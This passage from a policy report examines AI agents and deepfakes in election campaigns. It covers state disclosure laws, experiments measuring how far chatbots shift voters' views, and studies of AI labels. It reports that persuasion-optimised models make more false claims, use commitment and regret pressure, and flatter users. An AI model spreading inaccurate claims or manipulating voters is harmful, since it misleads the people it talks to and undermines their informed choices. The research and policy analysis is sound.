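The Wisconsin message would have been legal under all of these rules, and its reference to a "virtual assistant" was more than federal law required. Wisconsin requires notices on AI-made political messages, but only on audio and video. A rival group could have run the same operation under the name "Sarah from Milwaukee" without breaking any of the laws in the table outside New Jersey, as long as it did not use an autodialer.

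A state could require AI agents to identify themselves in any medium. Like other AI notices, this would be compelled speech, and courts have not settled how strictly to examine it. But the notice would take only a few words, and it would not spoil a joke or cover the screen. It would also identify the speaker, which the Supreme Court in *Citizens United* thought could help voters judge a message. Legislators would have to decide how the rule should apply when a volunteer handles hundreds of conversations a day by glancing at replies an agent has drafted and pressing "send".

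### False texts in North Dakota

In 2025 North Dakota passed House Bill 1204, which extended its law on false political advertising to text messages, phone calls and social media posts. North Dakota Monitor's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising* reports that it is a misdemeanour to publish a political advertisement that is "untrue, deceptive or misleading", knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. On the day of the state's 2024 primary, voters had received anonymous texts falsely saying that Julie Fedorchak, a Republican candidate for Congress, had dropped out. State Senator Sean Cleary, who had managed her campaign, amended the bill on the Senate floor.

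This law applies whether a person or an AI wrote the message, so it would cover the Fedorchak texts, provided the state could find the sender. That makes it better suited to texting than HB 1167, which would probably not have required even a notice on those messages.

North Dakota's law on false political advertisements is hard to apply to an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly tells one voter that the other candidate has withdrawn. A court would first have to decide whether a reply in a private conversation is an "advertisement". If it is, prosecutors would have to show that someone on the campaign knew the reply was false or was reckless about its truth, and probably nobody there had seen it. In defamation cases, failing to check a claim is not enough to show recklessness, because the publisher must have had serious doubts about its truth. If North Dakota's courts took the same view,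 a campaign that read its agent's transcripts and noticed errors would be at greater risk than one that never looked at them.

HB 1204 may not survive a court challenge. North Dakota is in the Eighth Circuit, which struck down a similar Minnesota ban in *281 Care Committee*. North Dakota's law is at least as broad, since it also covers merely "misleading" statements. A ban limited to false claims about how to vote, or about whether a candidate is still running, would have a much better chance in court and would still cover the texts that led to the bill.

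## How do AI agents change voters' minds?

In experiments, AI models change people's political opinions mainly by giving them many facts, or claims that sound like facts. A conversation of about ten minutes often moves people around ten points on a 100-point scale, which is a lot for a political message. It is much less certain that a campaign's agent could do the same to voters who never signed up for a study.

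### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults held text conversations with 19 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3. The researchers gave the model a position on one of 707 issues and told it to persuade the participant. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

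Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word text by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points further.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, but there was no reliable gain among models that companies had refined for commercial use. That refinement, called post-training, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training, but probably the same size, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

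Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, this added 2.3 points to a reported baseline of 7.3. The small model Llama 3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to 9, which appears to be the source of the study's headline figure of 51 per cent. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. The method therefore mostly helps weak models catch up. This matters for elections because a campaign could run a model as small as Llama 3.1-8B on its own computers, without a large AI company's safeguards.

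The model's instructions, or prompt, also affected how persuasive it was. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6, or 27 per cent more. Some techniques borrowed from human persuaders did worse than the basic instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which the canvasser asks about someone's experiences and listens without judging.

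Changes that made a model more persuasive usually also led it to make more checkable factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness between the study's conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models.

### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not.

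That average does not show the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate. Newer models were not reliably more accurate. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

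The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and prompt would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. Each conversation would contain about 22 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with about six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average condition. A voter would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

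The agents' persuasiveness does not seem to come from their false claims. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep making factual claims probably runs short of accurate ones. If so, a campaign could limit its agent to checked claims and lose some persuasive power only because the agent would have less to say.

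### Conversations during real elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI model that argued for one of two leading candidates. They ran these experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and ran a fourth on a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelic drugs. The models shifted the views of a candidate's opponents more than they strengthened those of supporters, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*.

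Participants placed themselves on a 100-point scale between the two candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that, in the American experiment, conversations of about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. For the effect in the other direction, 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.51 points towards Trump, but study co-author Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that it was 2.3 points when the discussion focused on specific political issues. The two figures may describe different sets of conversations.

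People can shift on this scale without changing their vote, so the researchers also asked them how they would vote if the election were held that day. The last column of the table shows the gap between people who talked to one candidate's model and people who talked to the rival's, which is larger than the effect of either model alone.

| Election | Participants | Movement among a candidate's opponents | Extra share choosing the model's candidate |
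|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris; 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump | Harris 3.1 points; Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Up to about 10 points | Carney 8.4 points; Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Up to about 10 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 points; Nawrocki 6.3 |

Nobody has established why Canadians and Poles moved so much further than Americans. Americans may have moved less because they already knew a lot about Trump and Harris, and so learned less from the models.

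About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a research summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

Nature Asia (2025) reports that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. It quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the study, as saying that this happened despite explicit instructions to be truthful. They attribute it to imbalances in what the models "know". A Republican campaign that used such a model honestly might therefore have to check its claims more than a Democratic one would.

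Lin and colleagues also tested how much facts mattered by telling some models to avoid them. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre model normally raised the share of people who would vote for him by 7.2 points, but by 2.5 points when told to avoid facts. For Mark Carney and both Polish candidates, removing facts made no significant difference to people's choice of candidate. The evidence that facts matter is therefore less consistent for voting than for issues.

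### Newer models and human rivals

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) points out that neither of those studies used a model newer than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 people in August and November 2025, on raising the federal minimum wage and on giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition. They measured the percentage of participants who took the model's side afterwards, so their figures are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale.

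The August experiment compared the chatbots with a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a human advocate argued for the tuition policy. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 raised it by 20.3 on average. Claude had the largest effect, 22.4 points, and Grok the smallest, 18.8. A technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank, so the researchers used results from an earlier study. After adjusting for differences between the samples, they estimated effects of 5.9 points for a human-made ad and 13.6 for the models. The conversations also took up more of people's attention, since the typical participant received 614 words from the chatbot.

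In November the researchers tested newer models but did not compare them with humans. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the fact-based prompt from Hackenburg's 2025 experiments.

| Model | Plain prompt | Fact-based prompt | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points | 18.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points | 15.6 points |
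| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points | 14.7 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points | 11.8 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude is the most persuasive model, but GPT-5 did better with the plain prompt, and the margins of error in the combined results overlap. The fact-based prompt helped Claude and Grok while nearly halving GPT-5's effect. (Hardly any model declined to persuade. In one conversation out of thousands, Claude set out both sides instead.)

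The best evidence against the idea that facts are what change minds comes from Chen and colleagues, who also had a model rate each conversation for ten techniques. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, while those that urged people to take concrete action were much more persuasive. These are only correlations, and a model may urge action because someone already seems convinced. The ratings also measured how prominently a conversation used sources and figures, whereas Hackenburg's team counted claims, and a model can make dozens of claims without citing anything.

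In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with a wider range of human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all with fact-based instructions, on ten British policy questions. Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners' views by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching, which included practice against the AI, raised the debaters' effect to 9.7 points, still less than the models'.

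The AI's advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did as well as the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

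### Does personal data help?

Firms like Cambridge Analytica led campaigns to expect that a voter's personal data would make her easier to persuade. Most experiments with language models find only a small benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 information about each participant and found its tailored messages no more persuasive, statistically, than its general ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear gain from tailoring. (They found none from interaction either, unlike Hackenburg's much larger study the same year.)

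In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data, including people's explanations of their views and details such as age, ideology and party. On average, using this data added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives a much larger figure. It cites an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent over a persuader without personal data. But Salvi's team compared personalised GPT-4 with human debaters, so the figure also includes any advantage GPT-4 already had over people.

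In their Polish election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that withholding personal information made no significant difference to whom people would vote for. It did seem to remove a 4.4-point gain in how likely Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters said they were to vote, but this may be chance, since his opponent's supporters showed no such pattern.

These experiments do not isolate the effects of two ways a campaign can tailor a message. First, a conversational model can respond to what a person writes, so even the "non-personalised" versions were tailored to some extent. Second, the researchers assigned the topics, whereas a campaign can use its data to choose one. The woman worried about her father's care might pay little attention to an excellent argument about tariffs, and no experiment here measured what a campaign gains by writing to her about care instead.

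### Getting people to act

Campaigns need people to vote, donate and volunteer as well as agree with them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro urge 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions. Signing required a name and an email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

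The methods that worked best for changing opinions differed from those that worked best for getting signatures. The fact-based prompt was among the best at raising support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight at getting people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and asking for small commitments before larger ones raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques produced the largest increase, 23.7 points. The changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

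AI also did well at raising money. In the last of the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Turnout matters most in an election. In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues found that the models raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the candidate they argued for by two to three points, and by more among those who were not already certain to vote. They found no significant overall gain in Canada. The American gain may not mean higher turnout, because people can say they will vote and then not do so.

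### Is giving people facts manipulative?

These experiments mostly suggest that AI agents change voters' minds by giving them relevant facts, a more respectable method than the hidden psychological pressure that critics have often worried about. An agent that answers a voter's doubts about a housing plan with a dozen such facts is giving her reasons, as persuasion should.

But some of those reasons are false, and people cannot tell which. In the experiments with debaters, participants whose partners made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to, and they felt they had learned just as much. A voter who reasons carefully from such claims is not at fault, but her conclusion still rests on bad evidence.

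A campaign's responsibility for its agent's false claims depends on what the campaign knew and did. A language model may say something false without anyone intending it, so an isolated error is like the volunteer's honest mistake about a polling place. But a campaign is reckless, in Marcia Baron's sense, if it tells its agent to use as many facts as possible, knows that this tends to produce more false claims, and never checks them.

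Checking every claim would not catch every misleading argument. Rand said in remarks carried by The Good Men Project that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The leaflet about tripled deaths misled in this way.

It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases the agent is persuading people with reasons, but in the third it is exploiting a mental shortcut, much as the attack ad does with frightening music. Nobody could check 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, so the third explanation is plausible. Researchers could test it by comparing a few strong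 arguments with the same arguments surrounded by weak ones.

The petition experiments raise a different concern. Helping a supporter plan her trip to the polls is harmless, since she wants to go. Asking her for a series of small commitments, or dwelling on how much she will regret doing nothing, is closer to the pressure that some philosophers consider manipulative. If these methods get more people to act than facts do, campaigns that want turnout or donations have a reason to prefer them.

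### From a paid study to a real campaign

Participants in these experiments agreed to take a paid survey. Many seem to have enjoyed the conversations, since in the 2025 study they could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. However, they had set time aside, whereas a campaign's text message can arrive while someone is cooking dinner.

Knowing that they are talking to a machine does not seem to stop people from being persuaded. Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and it still shifted their views. In the debate experiments, the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. None of these studies tested an agent that pretends to be a human volunteer.

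The format matters more. The models did best when they sent nearly 300 words at a time, which is too long for an ordinary text message. An agent that keeps to ordinary texts is more like the version that the researchers slowed down and shortened, which was about 4 points less persuasive but still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Nearly all of the evidence concerns typed conversation, so it applies less to phone agents. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had 24 people discuss general topics aloud with GPT-5 and found that it changed their views, but the sample was too small to compare speech with text.

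Rival campaigns can also use agents. If a voter talks to agents from both sides, the effects might cancel out, or the more recent conversation might have more influence. None of these experiments had the same person talk to opposing agents about a candidate, so they don't show which happens.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their experiments on British policy 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An agent would therefore have the most effect shortly before people vote, or would need to talk to them more than once, which nobody has tested.

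The biggest obstacle is that few voters reply. If the roughly 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had each moved 10 points towards Chris Taylor, the average shift among the 1.1 million people texted would have been 0.09 points. If they had each moved 15.9 points, the effect of the most persuasive combination, the average shift would have been 0.14 points.

The table converts this into votes, using the before-and-after changes in vote choice from the election experiments. The pro-Harris model raised her share by 2.1 points, and the pro-Poilievre model raised his by 7.2. The last two rows use the highest reply rate that Vector Political gave Javaid, with a fifth of the replies becoming long exchanges.

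| Assumption, for 1.1 million people texted | Conversations | Effect on vote choice | Extra votes | Share of everyone texted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin reply rate, American effect | 10,000 | 2.1 points | About 210 | 0.02% |
| Wisconsin reply rate, larger Canadian effect | 10,000 | 7.2 points | 720 | 0.07% |
| 10% reply, and only long exchanges count | 22,000 | 7.2 points | About 1,600 | 0.14% |
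| 10% reply, and every reply counts | 110,000 | 7.2 points | About 7,900 | 0.72% |

The first two rows are the most realistic, and they may still be too high. Some of the 10,000 people who responded in Wisconsin may only have asked the group to stop texting. If the vote came a month after the conversations and a third of the effect remained, the first row would fall to about 70 votes. However, each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two. A few hundred votes would make no difference in most statewide races, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

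Science in Poland reports that the effects in the American election experiment were roughly four times those of traditional ads in 2016 and 2020. In the direct comparison by Chen and colleagues, a conversation was only about one and a half times as effective as a video. By those ratios, 10,000 conversations have the same effect as 15,000 to 40,000 ad viewings, a number that a statewide television campaign would quickly exceed. CBS News reports that agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, so campaigns are limited by how many voters want to talk.

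The people who do reply may also differ from those in the studies. If they are mostly existing supporters, an agent will change few minds but might help with turnout and donations. If they are undecided people with questions, it could change more minds than the studies' averages suggest. Responses vary widely even in a laboratory. When Moore and colleagues tracked 84 people's beliefs during conversations with GPT-5, about half barely changed their views, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted.

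A field experiment could replace most of these assumptions with measurements, but none appears to have been published on a campaign's AI agent. A campaign could easily run one by randomly leaving some of the voters on its list out of the texting, then comparing the two groups' turnout through public records and their choice of candidate through a survey. Because only about 1 per cent of voters reply, the groups would have to be very large to detect an effect on votes. A cheaper design would wait until voters replied, then randomly give them either the agent or a short standard answer. That would measure what the conversation adds among voters willing to have one.

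## Do AI labels protect voters?

Most state laws on election deepfakes allow a fake that carries a disclaimer, so these laws protect voters only as well as disclaimers do. In experiments, people often miss small labels. A clear warning makes them less likely to believe a deepfake, though many still rely on it. Labels do little to make a written argument less persuasive, but they do seem to hurt sponsors, including honest ones.

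### Noticing the label

In 2024, New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional county commission candidates, some with a notice that Michigan or Florida requires. Up to 37 per cent recalled no notice about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that many viewers also missed a disclaimer in small type in a later study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants.

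Campaigns can make AI labels easy to miss. When the National Republican Senatorial Committee had a synthetic James Talarico read out his old posts, it put the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in the bottom right-hand corner (The American Prospect, *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes*, 2026).

The best evidence on label placement comes from commercial ads. TV Technology's *Study* reports that MediaScience, a research firm, tested four kinds of label on 900 Americans. Awareness that AI had made the ad rose by 28 per cent with text during the first three seconds and by 36 per cent with text throughout. An icon was the least effective, although 42 per cent of respondents preferred it. These results support Michigan's rule that a deepfake's label must stay on screen for the whole video. Ken Paxton's AI ad against Talarico had no label for its first 20 seconds, a much longer delay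 than any MediaScience tested.

In the *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026), 43 per cent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the midterm campaign. The true share could be higher, because people who are still fooled don't know it.

### What viewers believe after a warning

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-made images that had circulated on social media. On average, labels reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to the 40th. The researchers measured belief after a short unrelated task, so they don't know how long the effect lasts.

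Warnings also reduce the influence of deepfake videos without removing it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official admitting that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist.

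The table shows the share of people in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason. The "real" videos were unaltered footage of actors.

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake confession to bribery | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Real confession to bribery | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Fake confession to eating meat | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
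| Real confession to eating meat | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

The specific warning nearly halved the number who relied on the fake bribery confession. But when background noise drowned out the confession, only 10 per cent thought Carter was guilty, so much of the video's influence remained despite the warning. About half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it, so disbelief in the warning does not explain this remaining influence.

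However, participants knew almost nothing else about Carter. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule out that some of them treated the video as part of a story and answered according to the plot.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 UK adults. Participants read an account of a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness blaming a local politician. A specific warning reduced how guilty people thought he was. It accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in their judgements in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second, after allowing for the other factors tested. But people who received the warning still thought him guiltier than those who never saw the video.

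Spearing and colleagues also used a fictional politician. They suggest that a warning may work better when a fake clearly contradicts what a well-known person has said or done, and voters already know something about a sitting senator. But the warning in their study appeared alone for at least five seconds before the video, making it far more prominent than most campaign disclaimers.

Spearing and colleagues plausibly suggest that some influence remains because a warning removes one account of what happened without supplying another. If the politician was not driving, participants still didn't know who was. This is an argument for Michigan's requirement that an altered recording direct viewers to the original.

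A fuller explanation may work better than a label, but a campaign disclaimer has room for only one sentence of it. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade political deepfakes on 443 people and found that the deepfakes could create false memories of invented scandals. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories.

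Better deepfakes could also make warnings less effective. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, participants who recognised a fake mentioned the video itself, such as its visual flaws, more often than the warning. If future deepfakes lack such flaws, viewers may have only the warning to rely on.

### Why labels barely weaken an argument

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved readers by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, which is statistically indistinguishable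 from zero, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about two points. About 95 per cent of the readers told that AI wrote the message believed it.

It was reasonable for readers to ignore the label, because an argument for paying athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. A confession, by contrast, is evidence only if it happened, so learning that AI made it should change a viewer's mind. The result may not carry over to campaigns, though, because the label called the AI an "expert", which a campaign disclaimer would not, and few people have firm views on the policies tested.

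Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. This is compatible with the finding of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured changes in people's views, because people can judge an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it.

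Labels on chatbots show a similar pattern. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people using a chatbot that flattered them. A basic notice that they were talking to AI did not significantly change what they thought of it. Stronger warnings about flattery slightly reduced their trust, but not the chatbot's influence. A campaign chatbot that discloses that it is AI might therefore persuade voters as well as one that doesn't, as the election experiments also suggested.

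A deepfake can harm a politician even when viewers know it is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which viewers largely recognized videos of politicians as fake but still thought less of the politicians. If that holds more widely, the spoken disclaimer in Stacy Garrity's ad would not have fully protected Josh Shapiro.

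### The cost to the sponsor

Labels seem to hurt the candidate who uses them. Scott Brennen, who led the New York University study, told Marketplace in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that viewers thought less of a candidate whose ad was labelled if the candidate belonged to their own party or to no party. They already thought so little of the other party's candidates that a label made no difference. The effects were small, partly because many viewers missed the labels.

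In Brennen's study, AI labels on attack ads had an effect his team had not predicted. Without a label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. With a label, they thought less of the attacker, but their opinion of the target did not change. The label therefore did not repair any damage to the target's reputation, though in a two-candidate race the target still gains from a weaker opponent.

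The AAPC Foundation's study suggests that the label itself causes much of this reaction. It tested two versions of a mock ad for mayor with the same script, one conventional and one that used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version saw the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Approval dropped sharply when the notice appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI. Viewers also paid closer attention at that moment, which a voter might consider a benefit.

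This evidence deserves some caution. The foundation belongs to an association whose members make political ads, and Campaigns & Elections reports neither the number of participants nor the size of the drop. The word "manipulated" may also have caused part of the drop. In one of Wittenberg's experiments, a label with that word reduced belief about twice as much as one reading "AI-generated", so California's milder notice might hurt a campaign less.

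Studies of AI labels on commercial ads conflict. MediaScience found that none of the four labels it tested significantly harmed brand choice or attitudes, but the firm has an interest in reassuring advertisers because it also developed a platform for AI video. *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated*, an experiment with 304 people, found that disclosure reduced trust in both the ad and the organisation behind it, though it also raised trust in one way. Disclosure may hurt political campaigns more than commercial advertisers. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026), a study of more than 7,600 Americans, found that people generally dislike campaigns' use of AI.

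Campaigns that use AI agents openly may face a similar penalty. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK about a campaign conversation, describing the campaign's side as either a human or an AI chatbot. People judged the AI version less legitimate, and this reduced their trust in campaigns. They also reacted badly if the conversation was openly meant to persuade. Convos's impression that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting with AI may still be right, since the people who reply don't represent all voters.

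### Do labelling laws deter anyone?

A campaign can avoid the penalty for labelled ads by not using AI or by leaving off the label. Most of the AI ads that researchers counted in 2026 had no disclaimer, though many may not have legally needed one.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether election deepfake laws deter campaigns from using AI. The study collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025 and used detection software to estimate how much was AI-generated. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Overall, candidates in states with deepfake laws did not use measurably less AI than candidates elsewhere, although they used modestly less in federal races.

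This suggests that the laws have not made campaigns more cautious about AI in general, but it does not show that the laws failed. Most of them cover only deceptive content, whereas the researchers measured AI content of every kind. A law could stop every faked confession in a state without affecting the thousands of policy pages that candidates drafted with AI.

A labelling law can also give a campaign's opponents grounds to accuse it. Axios reports that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an AI ad that allegedly lacked a required label. The Republican called the ad satire. As with Vikki Goodwin's complaint in Texas, the accusation may matter more than any penalty.

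### Effects on unlabelled and real footage

If viewers expect labels on fakes, they may assume anything without a label is real. Wittenberg and colleagues warn of this "implied authenticity" effect, which would help sponsors who ignore the rules. The evidence for it is mixed. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which labels on some items made unlabelled ones more credible, and other research in which warnings about AI reduced trust in everything. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is stronger when voters see many political ads, some labelled and some not.

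Clark and Lewandowsky found that a generic warning made people less sure that Carter was guilty even when the video was real, without making them more likely to think it was a deepfake. They recommend avoiding such warnings altogether. A public campaign telling voters to beware of deepfakes could therefore help a politician who was really filmed taking a bribe.

False labels are a more direct danger. When the researchers wrongly flagged the real bribery video as a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 90 to 66 per cent. The drop for the real video about eating meat was too small to be statistically significant. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* uses the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine videos as fakes. A candidate who persuaded a platform to falsely label a damaging recording as a deepfake could benefit in the same way.

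Labeling harmless edits may cause a more common kind of harm. Under the broad notice rules in Michigan and California, an ad with an AI-generated street scene may need much the same notice as one with a fabricated confession. If viewers distrust both ads, the honest candidate loses support, and if they learn to ignore the notice, it no longer protects them from the fabricated confession.

### Choosing the words

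A notice can describe how someone made a video or deny that the events in it happened. Researchers at New York University compared these approaches and found clear differences in how people responded. Florida's notice described the ad as "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". Michigan's described the video as "manipulated" by technical means and added that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". People who saw Michigan's notice tended to attribute the ad to ordinary video editing. They may have misunderstood the technology, but the notice included the more important fact that the events shown did not happen.

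Wittenberg and colleagues tested wording more systematically, though they did not try Michigan's denial that the events occurred. In their first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label stating that AI had generated an image and that the image "could mislead people" reduced belief by 0.34. "AI-generated" on its own did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share a post in either experiment. A legislature that wants to correct false beliefs therefore has some reason to prefer a denial like Vermont's to California's mention of AI alone. No study appears to have compared the two directly, though one would cost little.

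The American Association of Political Consultants' *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* rejects the generic AI label. It recommends specific terms instead, such as "Dramatization" for an invented scene and "Re-enactment" for a documented event that nobody filmed. These terms are more informative, but the framework offers no evidence that viewers understand them better.

The framework also requires no label when a candidate has AI read her own script in a copy of her voice. Voters may disagree. Most of the likely voters in the foundation's October poll objected to such synthetic voices, and participants from both parties in the New York University study preferred a notice whenever an ad used AI, even harmlessly, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

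### Marks inside the file

A visible label depends on someone knowing that AI made an item and being willing to disclose it. Provenance marks put that information in the file. The best-known standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record of the camera or software that produced the file and any later edits. Software can check the signature to detect tampering. A watermark instead hides a pattern in the pixels or sound.

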